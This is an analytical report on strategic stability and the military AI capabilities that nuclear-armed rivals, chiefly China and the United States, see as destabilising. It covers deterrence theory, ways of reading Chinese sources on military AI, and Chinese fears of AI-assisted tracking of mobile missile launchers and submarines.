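# Which AI capabilities rival states regard as destabilising, and where they could agree on limits

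## What makes a military capability destabilising

Strategic stability is a condition in which no nuclear-armed state gains by striking first in a crisis or by rushing to build more weapons. A military capability is destabilising when it gives a state a reason to strike early, escalate or race to build weapons, whether or not the capability's owner intends that. American strategists developed the underlying ideas in the late 1950s for bombers and missiles, and analysts now apply them to artificial intelligence (AI). Perry World House (2026), a global-affairs centre at the University of Pennsylvania, finds that the spread of AI through the armed forces of nuclear-armed states causes "significant concern" and considerable interest in reducing the risks.

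Strategic stability has no settled definition. In 1990, the United States and the Soviet Union defined it as the absence of incentives for any country to launch a first nuclear strike (Carnegie Endowment, 2019). Officials have since used the term more broadly. Acton (2013), in *Reclaiming Strategic Stability*, lists three usages noticed by Edward Warner, a US representative at arms talks with Russia. The narrowest is the absence of incentives to use nuclear weapons first or to build more of them. A broader one is the absence of armed conflict between nuclear-armed states, and the broadest is something like peaceful and harmonious relations. Acton, a nuclear policy analyst, prefers a narrow definition because people who use the term in different senses talk past one another when they argue about particular weapons. *Stability by Any Other Name* (2025), which compares how different states interpret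 the term, also starts from the narrow sense.

### Retaliation, and how a state could lose it

A nuclear-armed state deters attack by threatening to retaliate, and it can retaliate only with the weapons that survive an attack. The strategist Albert Wohlstetter made this point in RAND's *The Delicate Balance of Terror* in 1958, when American debate focused on who had more bombers and rockets. Wohlstetter argued that comparing numbers reveals little, since one outmoded atomic bomb dropped from an obsolete aircraft might destroy a great many jets and missiles. Deterrence requires "a capability to strike second". Second-strike capability is the ability to retaliate with nuclear weapons after absorbing a first strike. States protect it by hiding their weapons, moving them about or putting them in hardened silos. Acton observes that every nuclear-armed state has missiles on road vehicles, submarines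 or both.

Counterforce threatens stability. It means attacking an opponent's nuclear weapons and the systems that direct them, rather than its cities. Many strategists think it is more dangerous to prepare for than attacks on cities, though it may sound more humane. *Cooperation Under the Security Dilemma* (Jervis, 1978) explains why. When neither side can protect its civilians, a state that can only destroy cities can credibly threaten to do so only in answer to an attack on itself or its closest allies, because it would suffer so much in return. A state that can destroy the other side's missiles is less constrained, because it may hope to strike and suffer little.

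Missiles that survive an attack are useless if no launch order reaches them. Nuclear command, control and communications (NC3) are the sensors, links, people and procedures through which leaders learn of an attack and order the use of nuclear weapons. An attacker who could blind the sensors or cut the links might disarm an opponent without hitting any missiles. Acton therefore says that a modern account of stability has to cover, among other things, non-nuclear weapons that could do this.

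A government that doubts its forces or its NC3 would survive an attack can adopt launch on warning, a posture of firing nuclear weapons after sensors report an attack but before it lands. Soviet planners developed this option from the early 1970s. Through the 1960s, according to Acton, their war plans had relied entirely on striking before the Americans did. Launch on warning makes a first strike less attractive to the enemy, but it relies completely on the sensors. In *The Strategy of Conflict* (1960), the economist Thomas Schelling pointed out that a warning system can mistake an attacking plane for a seagull, or a seagull for an attacking plane. Spending more may reduce both errors, but for a given budget, reducing one generally increases the other. Even after the Cuban missile crisis of 1962, the Carnegie Moscow Center notes, one superpower wrongly believed on several occasions that the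 other had fired missiles at it.

### How a weapon makes an unwanted war likelier

In *The Reciprocal Fear of Surprise Attack*, Schelling (1958) asked whether two governments that both prefer peace could still convince themselves to go to war. He looked for a "multiplier" effect, in which each side fears an attack, fears that the other fears one too, and so raises its estimate of the danger.

Counterforce weapons can be destabilising because they lower the level of suspicion at which striking first seems justified. Suppose a country would lose 100 units if its enemy struck first, *F* if it struck first itself (the damage from whatever forces the enemy had left), and nothing if peace held. If its leader puts the probability of an imminent attack at *p*, the expected loss from waiting is 100*p*, so striking first looks like the lesser evil once *p* exceeds *F*/100. When the enemy's forces can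 survive an attack, *F* is close to 100 and the leader would have to be almost certain before acting. If the country then acquires counterforce weapons good enough to reduce *F* to 20, the threshold falls to 20%. The enemy can make the same calculation, so it has more reason to fear an attack and to strike early, which raises *p* even though neither government has become more aggressive.

Strategists use the term crisis instability for a situation in which a state has reason to strike first because it fears the other side is about to. Missile defence is the usual example of an apparently harmless system that can cause it. If a country has 300 missiles and its rival builds 40 interceptors, the interceptors hardly matter against a salvo of all 300. But if the rival attacks first and destroys 270 missiles on the ground, the remaining 30 must get past 40 interceptors. Because the interceptors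 are most useful to a rival that strikes first, the other country sees them as part of an offensive plan. Jervis calls this a reversal of common sense, since under deterrence the offensive weapons are the ones that protect people. For this reason, some American arms controllers opposed interceptors around cities but favoured them around missile fields, where they would protect only the ability to retaliate.

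Real leaders would not calculate so neatly. Cold War analysts built detailed models of nuclear exchanges but, as Acton points out, left out panic, bad advice and poor communication because they could not quantify them. Acton also thinks a frightened government would be less likely to attempt a disarming strike than to fire one or a few weapons to scare its opponent into backing down. In 2013 only Russia had anything approaching the forces needed to attempt a disarming strike on the United States. Acton accepts the premise of a more basic objection, that wars have political causes and the details of missile forces seldom decide anything. The argument for stable forces is only that once relations have broken down, for whatever reason, it is far better if nobody feels pressed to shoot first.

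### Building more, and fear for the regime

The same vulnerability is destabilising over years as well as minutes. A state that fears for its second-strike capability in peacetime will add weapons, and its rival may mistake the additions for preparations to attack. This is called arms-race instability. Glenn Kent, a US Air Force general, found a clear example when the Pentagon requested a study of every available means of limiting the damage from a Soviet nuclear attack. According to Kent, in *Thinking About America's Defense*, the Soviet Union could overwhelm any such protection with a larger attack, at a lower cost than the United States had spent on the protection. Building defences would therefore have encouraged the Soviet Union to build more missiles. *Strategic Stability and Its Limits* recounts how such thinking arguably supplied the intellectual basis for the 1972 agreements that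 restricted missile defences and offensive arms, but adds that Washington continued to pursue nuclear coercion alongside stability.

Acton treats crisis instability and arms-race instability as one phenomenon on different timescales, and the historical cases support this view. Fear of a first strike has never led a state to use a nuclear weapon, but it has led states to do things that made use more likely. In October 1969, during a border crisis with the Soviet Union, the Chinese defence minister Lin Biao put China's nuclear forces on alert because he feared an imminent attack. In August 1978 the United States dispersed bombers from five bases after two Soviet missile submarines came unusually close to its east coast. Early in 1962 the Soviet leader, Nikita Khrushchev, learned that the United States had examined a first-strike plan during the previous summer's crisis over Berlin, and this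 seems to have been part of the reason he sent missiles to Cuba.

Some rulers also fear losing power. Jervis writes that Austria's leaders after the Napoleonic Wars dreaded foreign revolutions because these would encourage domestic groups to overturn the existing order, while Britain, more secure at home, could be relaxed about them. In the nuclear age, a leader who is losing a conventional war and expects the victor to impose a change of regime might use nuclear weapons as a last resort, even if no one threatens a first strike.

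Acton's definition of strategic stability excludes this motive, and there is good reason to treat it separately even under a broader definition, because it calls for different remedies. Hardened silos and better early warning reassure a government that fears a surprise attack, but not one that fears an uprising or an invasion. The remedies can also conflict. Some American strategists want the ability to destroy a cornered dictator's entire arsenal so that the dictator cannot use it for blackmail, and they accept that this may lead the dictator to put the arsenal on hair-trigger alert.

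### The security dilemma

Most of these cases are examples of what Jervis called the security dilemma, in which many of the steps a state takes to make itself safer make others less safe. Before 1914, Britain needed a strong navy to keep its shipping lanes open, but any navy strong enough to do that could also seize German colonies and cut off German trade. British leaders saw that a larger German fleet threatened them but often overlooked the threat their own fleet posed to Germany.

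A government that assumes its peaceful intentions are obvious to everybody takes a rival's objections as evidence that the rival has bad intentions. In 1949 Secretary of State Dean Acheson quoted the Bible, "The guilty flee when no man pursueth," when he told the US Senate that no country had cause to fear the NATO treaty unless it was planning aggression.

Jervis argued that the security dilemma is more severe when attack is easier than defence and when states cannot tell offensive arms from defensive ones. He thought Europe before the First World War came close to the worst case, in which both conditions hold. Missile submarines in 1978 were near the other extreme. Their missiles were probably too inaccurate to destroy many military targets and could not find other submarines, so each side could build as many as it liked without frightening the other. Offensive and defensive software seems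 likely to be hard to tell apart. For example, an outsider can hardly tell whether a program that sorts satellite images is meant to find tanks or mobile missile launchers.

"Destabilising" describes how someone perceives a capability. Jervis notes that decision makers act on how vulnerable they feel, which can differ from how vulnerable they are. Acton similarly says that foreign worries about American precision weapons and missile defences, "whether or not they are technically justified", could make a government in a crisis anxious about a pre-emptive strike. A state can therefore sincerely find its own system reassuring while its rival is sincerely alarmed by it.

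Rivals also do not need to share the theory for it to matter. Soviet leaders seem to have rejected the American doctrine of mutual vulnerability and planned to fight a nuclear war if one came. Acton replies to critics who stress this that such a government might have struck first if it believed an American attack was coming, which made it even more important that it not believe this. But a state may also profess fear as a bargaining position or as cover for other aims. Jervis cites British leaders in the 1930s, who mistakenly treated Hitler as an insecure defender with limited grievances.

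### What rivals can agree on

Rival states can make different kinds of agreement, which are easily confused. A limit is an agreed restriction on building, deploying or using a capability. A confidence-building measure is a voluntary step, such as a hotline or advance notice of a missile test, that reduces misunderstanding without changing anyone's capabilities. In joint research, scientists from rival states work on a shared technical problem. Joint research also restricts nothing, but it raises a separate concern because each side learns whatever the other contributes.

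An agreement can contain more than a limit on weapons. New START, the 2010 treaty on US and Russian long-range nuclear forces, capped the weapons and also provided for verification (procedures by which one party checks another's claims or compliance), exchanges of information, and a standing commission where the two sides could talk. The Nuclear Threat Initiative, a non-profit group that works on nuclear risk, lists the loss of all these among the harms of the treaty's expiry. A state can also offer some of these parts without the others. According to the Federation of American Scientists' *The Aftermath*, Russia offered in September 2025 to keep observing the treaty's central numerical limits for a year after it ended, without verification, and President Trump apparently gave no formal answer before the deadline.

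A state can have reason to help a rival feel safe, because a frightened rival is dangerous. In the late 1950s and early 1960s, some American analysts hoped that the Soviet Union would harden its missile sites, since a less vulnerable Soviet force would have less reason to fire early. In *Strategy of Conflict*, Schelling repeats the physicist Leo Szilard's paradox that a country might want to give foreign spies immunity, as they may be the only people who can convince the enemy that no surprise attack is coming. *Reciprocal measures for arms stabilization* (Schelling 2005, first published in 1960) presents this kind of cooperation as part of a sound military policy, requiring neither goodwill nor disarmament.

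The talks take two forms. Track I talks are official talks between governments, and only they can commit a state. Track II talks are unofficial talks between experts, who may inform the official talks and can suggest ideas that a diplomat could not.

### The states concerned, and where things stand

The United States, Russia and China, which Perry World House describes as nuclear "peers", matter most. The focus is mainly on China and the United States because they also lead in AI, and a limit that either rejected would not cover much of the most advanced work. Russia matters chiefly because of the size of its arsenal and its long record of negotiating over nuclear weapons. The three states also define stability differently. Acton found that the Russian government used the term for almost anything, and that much of the Chinese literature doubted that a concept based on balance and symmetry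 could apply to a relationship as unequal as China's with the United States.

When New START expired on 5 February 2026, the United States and Russia had no binding limits on their nuclear arsenals and no talks under way on new ones, for the first time in decades (Arms Control Association, *The End of New START and What's Next?*, 2026). Trump wants a new treaty that includes China, but China declines to negotiate because it has only a fraction of the warheads that the other two have (The New Arab, *New START treaty expires, removing constraints on Russia and US nuclear arms*, 2026). The United States and China have, however, begun talking again about AI. At a summit in Beijing in May 2026 they agreed on a new round of safety talks (Chow, *Renewed US-China AI dialogue serves US security interests*, 2026), and in September they agreed on a regular dialogue and a channel for AI-related incidents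 (Xinhua, *Urgent*, 2026). In November Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said that Trump and President Xi Jinping had also agreed that humans should always be involved in military decisions that use AI (AsiaOne, *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says*, 2026).

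## How analysts find out what a rival fears

A government may hide its fears so that enemies don't exploit a weakness, or exaggerate them to win concessions in talks or money at home. Outside analysts cannot read the secret papers that might show what it really fears, so they infer this from published texts, purchases and military behaviour. Most such published work on AI concerns China. Its armed forces, the People's Liberation Army (PLA), reveal little about their plans, but their officers and engineers write a great deal.

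In The Asan Forum's *Deciphering China's Intentions* (2019), the defence analyst Joel Wuthnow sorts the evidence into what the Chinese say, build and do. Texts differ in authority, meaning how closely they reflect decision-makers' views. The most authoritative tend to contain the least detail, so analysts usually need several kinds of text.

### Sources in order of authority

Leaders' speeches, party documents and defence white papers rank highest among analysts' sources. They show a government's priorities and timetables, but they are often vague. President Xi Jinping told the Communist Party congress in 2017 that China would have "world-class forces" by mid-century. Wuthnow points out that this could mean a military that has the best equipment, could defeat the United States in a regional war, or could operate anywhere, and that senior officials may not know which. Official texts also have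 several audiences. A vow to defeat Taiwanese independence may be meant to deter politicians in Taipei, please nationalists in China, or both. Policies also change. Hardly anyone in 1975 could have predicted China's goals for 1985, because Deng Xiaoping turned the country towards economic reform in 1978.

Doctrinal texts teach officers how their side expects to fight, so they go into more military detail. The best-known Chinese example is *Science of Military Strategy*, a textbook whose 2020 edition comes from the PLA's National Defense University. Such a book can show which attacks officers prepare for and what they would protect first, but it becomes outdated quickly, especially on AI. In *China's Military AI Roadblocks*, Bresnick (2024) found that the PLA had issued no official guidance on its concepts for intelligentised warfare, its name for warfare in which AI is used throughout sensing,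 command and weapons. Foreigners also have trouble obtaining doctrinal texts, and the PLA is responsible for much of that difficulty, according to the American defence website War on the Rocks.

Military newspapers are more current. *PLA Daily* is the official paper of the Central Military Commission, the party body that commands the armed forces, and its editors check that articles fit party positions. An article therefore shows what an officer may say in public, though not that the leadership agrees. Its weight depends partly on who wrote it. In January 2025 the paper published *Reflections on Warfare Brought by AGI*, in which Rong Ming and Hu Xiaofeng ask whether people could control artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI as capable as humans. Hu, a professor at the National Defense University, held the rank of major general and designed the PLA's first large computer wargaming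 system, so the essay deserves more attention than one by a junior officer. But it led to no visible follow-up, and a single essay does not show a consensus within the military.

Officers, engineers and academics write in professional journals mainly for one another. They discuss technical problems more openly than leaders do, but they are less involved in decisions, and some have no access to secret programmes.

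Procurement records are hard to place in this ranking, because they come from junior offices but show what an armed force is trying to obtain. *China's Military AI Wish List* (Probasco, Bresnick and McFaul, 2026) examines more than 9,000 AI-related requests for proposals that the PLA published in 2023 and 2024. It finds an emphasis on countering American advantages at sea and in space, with numerous requests for ways to detect US ships and submarines. Partly to make up for weaknesses it sees in its own officers, the PLA also wanted decision-support software, which sorts information or proposes options but leaves the decision to a person.

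These records have serious gaps. Secret requests are missing, most of the sums are small, and Probasco and colleagues found no request for a major weapons system. The documents have since gone offline, and the researchers do not cite individual ones because they are sensitive, so their reading is hard to check. A request also does not show that the PLA bought anything. Reuters reviewed Chinese tenders and patents but could not establish whether anyone had fulfilled a November 2024 request for AI-powered robot dogs (Taipei Times, 2025). Contract awards are better evidence because they at least show that the PLA chose a supplier. *Pulling Back the Curtain on China's Military-Civil Fusion* (McFaul, Bresnick and Chou, 2025) uses 2,857 contract award notices, by the count of their research centre, the Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET) at Georgetown University.

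Remarks in Track II talks have little formal authority, but an outsider can ask the speakers what they mean, which a reader can't do with a document. Since 2019 the Brookings Institution, a Washington think tank, and Tsinghua University in Beijing have brought together American and Chinese experts to discuss AI in national security. The two teams found that each side needed to write its own glossary of terms such as "autonomous weapons systems", "decision point" and "meaningful human control". A shared glossary might have hidden differences in how they understood these terms. Candour is still limited because participants know the other side is listening, and Wuthnow warns that well-informed Chinese experts can be hard to tell from merely prolific ones.

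### Reading the articles in bulk

An analyst can support almost any claim about a literature this large by quoting a handful of articles, so several researchers have chosen a set of articles by a stated rule and read through it. Ryan Fedasiuk did this for CSET in *Chinese Perspectives on AI and Future Military Capabilities* (2020), and Bresnick later did the same there. Jinghan Zeng of Lancaster University followed with *The US Factor in Chinese Perceptions of Militarized AI* (2025). Takagi, a colonel in Japan's army, used *PLA Daily* for *Is the PLA Overestimating the Potential of Artificial Intelligence?* (2025). The most recent material is in a RAND study by Wang, Lathrop and colleagues, *The People's Liberation Army's Perspectives on Artificial Intelligence* (2026).

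| Study | Texts | Years covered | Question |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fedasiuk | 58 journal articles by PLA officers, defence engineers and academics | 2016–2020 | How will AI affect military capabilities and strategic stability? |
| Bresnick | 59 journal articles, out of 130 read in full | 2020–2022 | What stands in the way of Chinese military AI? |
| Zeng | 140 academic articles with both "intelligent" and "military" in the title | 1988–2022 | How do Chinese experts see military AI, and how does the United States shape their view? |
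| Takagi | About 370 articles on military theory in *PLA Daily*, 132 of them on AI | 2023 | What does the PLA think AI can and cannot do? |
| Wang and colleagues | More than 100 items from 16 journals and the news media | January 2024–July 2025 | How does the PLA want to use AI, and what problems does it expect? |

Fedasiuk's experts expected AI to make targets easier to find and strike. They also thought it would undermine strategic stability, most often because it could increase the risk of miscalculation or reduce a state's ability to retaliate. Bresnick's experts were hopeful about AI too, but thought the PLA was behind the US military. They complained of poor data, inadequate sensors and weak testing, and many doubted that AI systems were trustworthy enough for war. Twenty of the 59 articles came from people affiliated with the PLA and 16 from the defence industry, so most were by insiders.

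Zeng shows how much of this discussion is about the United States. Ninety of the 140 articles mention it, and it is named more often than all other countries combined. Chinese interest in the subject was minimal until 2015, but rose quickly after Washington announced the Third Offset Strategy, a plan to keep its military lead through new technology, and after Google DeepMind's AlphaGo program beat a champion at the board game Go in 2016. The most cited article in the set is about AlphaGo's military potential. Hu Xiaofeng, who co-wrote it, said of military AI elsewhere that year, "Once we can't catch up, we may never catch up."

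All of these articles appeared before 2023, before large language models had spread through the armed forces. They are good evidence of Chinese experts' long-standing worries but not of their present ones. By 2024, according to Wang and colleagues, the typical PLA article was about a practical problem, such as how to speed up a kill chain (the steps from detecting a target to striking it) or coordinate a group of drones. Authors worried about AI hallucinations, hidden backdoors and "information cocoons", in which software steers commanders away from other explanations.

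The newer studies also seem to disagree. Wang and colleagues found little about escalation or uncontrolled AI, but Takagi reports that many of the 2023 articles raised both dangers, including unintended first strikes and military operations that outpace political leaders. The choice of texts probably explains much of the difference. The journals RAND searched include *Tactical Missile Technology* and *Control Theory and Applications*, whose contributors have little reason to discuss how a crisis might unfold. Chinese nuclear specialists do discuss it, as China Brief's *Experts See Risk and Reward to Integrating AI in Nuclear Weapons* shows. However, the RAND team also searched *PLA Daily*, so the newspaper may have covered these dangers less after 2023.

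The subject's absence from a set of engineering journals is weak evidence that the PLA is unafraid. Wang and colleagues do not claim to know why it is missing. PLA researchers may not be interested, or they may discuss it only in classified journals or leave it to civilian experts. In many cases the team could read only an abstract. Their material also contains an exception, an article in which scholars at the PLA's National University of Defense Technology warn that autonomous weapons could start an arms race and make a "hegemonic country" more willing to intervene abroad.

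### Cheap talk and costly behaviour

A more basic objection is that even a perfect sample may be cheap talk, meaning statements that prove little because the speaker loses nothing if they are false. The Scholar's Stage's *The World That China Wants (Part I)* describes a school of thought that would ignore stated intentions altogether. Its adherents argue that leaders have an incentive to lie and nobody can prove what they intend, so analysts should count military platforms and economic output instead.

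Some public statements are weak evidence of what a rival fears. When Google loosened its restrictions on military uses of AI in early 2025, one of the PLA's official social media accounts warned the United States against "opening Pandora's box". At the time, PLA researchers were publishing work on putting AI into their own kill chains. The warning embarrassed a rival and committed China to nothing, so the PLA could have issued it even if no one there was afraid.

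Fedasiuk turned to officers and engineers partly because of this problem. They write in Chinese for Chinese specialists, and Bresnick thinks they are unlikely to misrepresent a technology deliberately. That is a fair reason to doubt that their articles are meant to deceive foreigners, but they may still want to impress their superiors.

Counting a rival's weapons doesn't reliably show what it fears, because the same purchase can have several motives. Wuthnow argues that some of China's growing capabilities come from rivalry between its armed services. The navy stresses distant missions that require aircraft carriers, the air force has moved into operations over water, and the army insists on its importance to a Taiwan campaign to avoid losing funds.

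A better test is to look for behaviour that would make sense for a frightened government but would be wasteful for one that was only pretending. In an invented example, an analyst thinks a government is equally likely to fear a rival's AI-assisted submarine tracking or to be bluffing. If 90% of frightened governments would complain in public, but so would 80% of bluffers, a complaint raises the probability of real fear only to 90/(90 + 80), or 53%. If 60% of frightened governments would spend heavily on quieter submarines, compared with 10% of bluffers, the spending alone raises the probability to 60/(60 + 10), or 86%. But even expensive acts can be poor evidence, because if an unafraid navy would want quieter submarines anyway, the 10% becomes much larger.

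Political scientists call an action of this kind a costly signal when a state uses it to convince others. *Demonstrating Restraint* (Patell and Guest, 2026) distinguishes four kinds of cost. A state pays a sunk cost at once, as when it mobilises troops, and an instalment cost over the following years. It pays a reducible cost now but may later recover part of it. When it ties its hands, it pays only if it breaks its commitment. The paper is about how the United States could reassure its rivals, but the same costs help an outsider judge whether a rival's alarm is real.

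The most common evidence of a rival's fears is what it buys to guard against them. China is paying for a much larger nuclear arsenal, and Brookings' *Chinese perspectives on strategic stability engagement with the United States* presents this growth as a way to make sure that both countries could retaliate. The spending is real and fits that explanation, but some American experts see the same missiles as a threat. Looking at what the money buys can help to decide between these readings, because hiding launchers and protecting communications suggests fear of a first strike more clearly than adding warheads does.

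Changes in deployment are harder to fake, because they wear out equipment and may provoke the other side. Lin Biao's nuclear alert in 1969 and the dispersal of American bombers in 1978 are good evidence of fear. But such changes mostly happen in a crisis, when it is late to start negotiating over the cause.

The limits a state places on itself can also show what it fears. If its leaders fear losing control of military AI, they might keep it out of certain decisions and accept that their forces will react more slowly. This would be strong evidence of their fear if outsiders could confirm it. Satellite images quickly disproved Xi's 2015 pledge not to militarise the Spratly Islands in the South China Sea, but they cannot show which software a headquarters uses. Until someone can check a promise about software, it is almost no evidence of what a state fears.

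Very powerful AI would make costly signals less reliable. Patell and Guest point out that a sacrifice that looks large today might be trivial to a state that expected AI to give it dominance, so an aggressive government could make it, wait and then break its promise. Leaders may also change, or want different things once they have more power. Both problems affect promises of restraint more than expressions of fear, but a government's fears can change with its leaders too. A CSET brief of October 2023 notes that private companies lead much of AI development and that their motives may differ from their government's. A company's decision to hold back a product is therefore weak evidence of what its government fears.

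### How the evidence misleads

People who write about a threat often want money to meet it. Wang Li, who worked for the state-owned defence company China Electronics Technology Group, wrote in 2017 that China "urgently needs to catch up" in military AI. The company stood to benefit if the government agreed. Zeng finds that Chinese authors repeatedly use the American lead to argue for more state support, and that the sample leans towards enthusiasts. Li Hao and Du Yanbo, who warned that hasty adoption of AI would bring "inefficiency, confusion, and disorder", were among the few exceptions. Wanting money probably makes writers overstate the threat, but their fear may still be real, since people may seek funds because they are worried.

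Censorship, by contrast, may lead authors to understate the PLA's weaknesses, because criticising it can damage a career. Bresnick therefore counted a recommendation to improve something as a sign that the author thought China was weak in it. This rule is sensible, but it requires guessing what an author left out. Censors may also remove whole publications, and outsiders cannot measure how much is missing.

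Translation has caused at least one substantial dispute. The Chinese term *tongyong rengong zhineng* can mean either artificial general intelligence (AGI) or general-purpose AI, the kind a factory or hospital might adopt. In China Brief (2025), Matthew Johnson argued that AGI had become central to Beijing's strategy. The translator of Rong and Hu's *PLA Daily* essay, *Reflections on Warfare Brought by AGI*, replies that much of Johnson's evidence fits the general-purpose reading better. The difference matters because a government racing towards AGI might fear losing the race, while one that mainly wants AI in its factories might worry more about access to chips. Rong and Hu's own meaning is clear, because they give the Chinese term once and then use the English letters "AGI".

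Analysts also tend to assume that a rival thinks as they do, which intelligence officers call mirror-imaging. This can affect the design of a study as well as its conclusions. The RAND team compared PLA writings with a list of problems common in Western literature, and by that standard the PLA has "blind spots". A Chinese reader with a different list might find as many in American journals. Fedasiuk found worries about strategic stability and Bresnick found obstacles, but each had asked about that subject. These results aren't wrong, but they can't show how much a subject matters to the PLA compared with everything else. Chinese analysts make similar mistakes. According to research that Patell and Guest cite, Chinese military researchers treated Google DeepMind's achievements as an extension of American state power, although the company was not working to a government plan.

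Chinese sources are also becoming harder for outsiders to reach, according to *China's Thickening Information Fog* (Victor, 2024) and *Studying a Closing China*. Recorded Future (2025), a threat-intelligence company, adds that Chinese counterintelligence could use generative AI to produce convincing false documents, which would make even plentiful sources less trustworthy.

### A worked example: the AGM-158C missile

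The AGM-158C Long Range Anti-Ship Missile is a stealthy American weapon with a range of nearly 1,000 kilometres. Chinese experts in Fedasiuk's set of articles named it as one of their main reasons for worrying about American military AI. They feared that such advances could overwhelm Chinese air defences, expose command systems or leave China less time to respond to an attack.

This evidence has little authority because it comes from journal articles by officers, engineers and academics between 2016 and 2020. It shows that specialists were worried, but not that Xi or the Central Military Commission were. Some of these specialists may also have had an interest in presenting the missiles as dangerous, since a greater threat justifies a larger air defence budget.

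The concern is specific. A missile that is hard to detect gives a ship's crew little time to react, so it could be destabilising in a crisis at sea even though it carries no nuclear warhead. But this could be the same worry every navy has about a good enemy missile, and it doesn't prove that Chinese experts expected the missile to threaten their nuclear forces.

Later behaviour gives this some support. SOFX's *Chinese Researchers Simulate US Missile Attack Using LRASM Parameters* (2025) describes a Chinese war game near the Pratas Islands in the South China Sea, in which American forces fired ten LRASMs at a large destroyer escorting an aircraft carrier. The simulation was part of an effort to develop countermeasures, so researchers were still taking the missile seriously several years after Fedasiuk's articles. According to EurAsian Times' *China Simulates U.S. Stealth Missile Attack*, the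 team said its data came from open sources and "long-term accumulation". A simulation costs little, though, and the researchers may have published it to tell Washington that China could cope. The PLA's many requests for technology to find American ships cost more and are consistent with the same worry. But that technology would also help China attack those ships, so the requests do not show whether the motive was fear or ambition.

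A sincere fear can still be mistaken. Fedasiuk found that Chinese experts tended to overestimate American military AI compared with public reporting, sometimes because they relied on outdated or wrong projections of US spending. He compared this to the "missile gap" of the late 1950s, when many Americans wrongly believed that the Soviet Union was ahead in long-range missiles. That belief encouraged the United States to build more of its own, and the Chinese experts likewise cited their country's lag as a reason to speed up its research.

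Chinese specialists very probably see the missile as a serious threat to their fleet, and their concern has lasted. The evidence that China's leaders regard it as a danger to strategic stability is much weaker. Part of the wider alarm rested on mistaken estimates, so better information about American systems might reduce that alarm without any limit on weapons, provided that Chinese officials believed the information.

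### A checklist for other states

The same approach works elsewhere with a different mix of sources. Puranen and Kukkola (2025), in *A Eurasian Paradigm of Intelligent Warfare*, compare Chinese and Russian writings on AI and military power. The United States publishes far more of its strategies, budgets and political arguments, which is why Wuthnow thinks Chinese observers can judge American intentions more precisely than Americans can judge China's. With so much material, the main danger is picking only the documents that fit. For any state, a reader can take these steps:

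1. Write the fear down as a claim that could turn out to be false. "Russia fears American AI" is too vague to test. "Russian planners fear that AI will help the United States find their mobile missiles" is specific enough.
2. Find the highest-ranking person who has expressed the fear, and the most detailed account of it. If only engineers have described it, do not attribute it to the government.
3. Ask what the speaker would gain if people believed the claim, such as a budget, a promotion or an advantage in negotiations.
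4. Check the important words in the original language, and find out how the speaker uses them elsewhere.
5. Before treating silence as evidence, ask where people in that country would discuss such a fear, and whether anyone has looked there.
6. Decide in advance what a frightened government would buy, move or give up that an unafraid one would not. Then see whether it has done so.
7. Look for signs that the state is building the capability it condemns. It may sincerely fear the capability in a rival's hands and still want it, but it is then unlikely to accept a limit that binds only itself.
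8. Judge separately whether the fear is sincere and whether it is correct. Information may be enough to calm a mistaken fear, while a well-founded one may require a change in the rival's forces.
9. Note the date of each source, and give less weight to anything older than the AI systems now in use.

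## China's fear of losing its ability to retaliate

Many Chinese specialists in nuclear strategy think the most dangerous military AI is the kind that would help an opponent find and disable China's nuclear forces. *AI in Chinese, Indian and US Nuclear Postures, Norms and Systems* (Saalman, 2026) summarises an early version of this argument, written in 2018 by Chen Qi and Zhu Rongsheng for Tsinghua University's Center for International Security and Strategy. They argued that AI could do great harm without overturning the balance between the major powers, just by making nuclear retaliation less credible. They wrote that American work on tracking mobile missile launchers had already increased concern in China and Russia.

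The same centre was still making this argument in June 2026. In the essay collection *Development, Application, and Governance of Artificial Intelligence in China and the U.S.* (Xiao, Sun and colleagues, 2026), Qi Haotian writes that AI-assisted reconnaissance and strike weapons make it "both a possibility and a temptation" for the stronger side to deprive the other of its second-strike capability. The weaker side could then have to choose between using its weapons and losing them.

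China has particular reasons to worry. It has promised since 1964 never to use nuclear weapons first, so its ability to deter depends on the weapons that would survive an attack. It has also had far fewer nuclear weapons than its main rivals. Jia and Wang (2020), in *人工智能技术对战争形态的影响及其战略意义* ("The Impact of AI Technology on the Forms of War and Its Strategic Significance"), quote an estimate of 290 Chinese warheads in 2019, when the United States had 1,750 deployed and more than 6,000 in total. China has been enlarging its arsenal since then.

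The most authoritative text on the subject is a Chinese government white paper from November 2025. According to Saalman, it describes efforts to make China's nuclear forces more survivable and to improve their early warning, command and control, ability to penetrate defences, and speed of response. The passage does not mention AI. The claim that AI threatens these forces' survivability comes mainly from academics and military writers.

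### Finding mobile launchers

A mobile launcher survives by moving before an opponent can attack its location. If a satellite stops tracking a launcher that can drive at 40 kilometres an hour, then half an hour later the launcher could be anywhere within about 1,250 square kilometres of open ground, an area far too large to attack with a few conventional missiles. An opponent can shrink this area by observing the launcher more often or by predicting where it will go.

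AI could help with both. In *美国军备人工智能化对中美战略稳定的冲击* ("The Impact of US AI Militarisation on China–US Strategic Stability"), Ding and Jiang (2025) describe how the United States might use software to sort images and signals from satellites, drones and other sensors, pick out missile bases and silos, and flag unusual activity. Over time, the software could learn where launchers usually go. In one example, RQ-170 stealth drones secretly drop sensors, and a computer system turns the readings into a constantly updated picture of missile bases and patrol patterns.

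There is little public evidence that the United States can do this reliably. Ding and Jiang took the drone example from a 2015 article by two American scholars, Austin Long and Brendan Rittenhouse Green. They also cite University of Missouri researchers who trained software to recognise suspected Chinese air-defence sites in satellite images, and press reports of a secret American project that uses AI to predict missile launches. Recognising a missile site in a photograph is much easier than following a missile truck that spends most of its time in a tunnel. Saalman notes that Chinese academic work on AI and nuclear weapons draws heavily on Western writing, so Chinese authors may have repeated some Western exaggerations. Chinese planners still have to consider that secret American systems may be better than the public ones.

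### Trailing submarines and swarming launchers

Missile submarines are hard to find in the open ocean, but they must pass through narrow waters to reach their patrol areas. Chinese analysts surveyed by China Brief describe how large numbers of cheap underwater drones could monitor those narrow waters. Once a drone had identified a submarine, drones would follow it continuously and could attack it or keep it out of certain areas.

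Parts of such a system already existed in 2017, when the US Navy used an MQ-9 drone to hunt submarines in an exercise. As Jia and Wang describe it, floating sonar buoys sent signals to the drone, which passed them to a ground station. Software there generated a search plan, which the station sent back to the drone. Jia and Wang expected this arrangement to search a wider area faster than crewed aircraft could, and without interruption.

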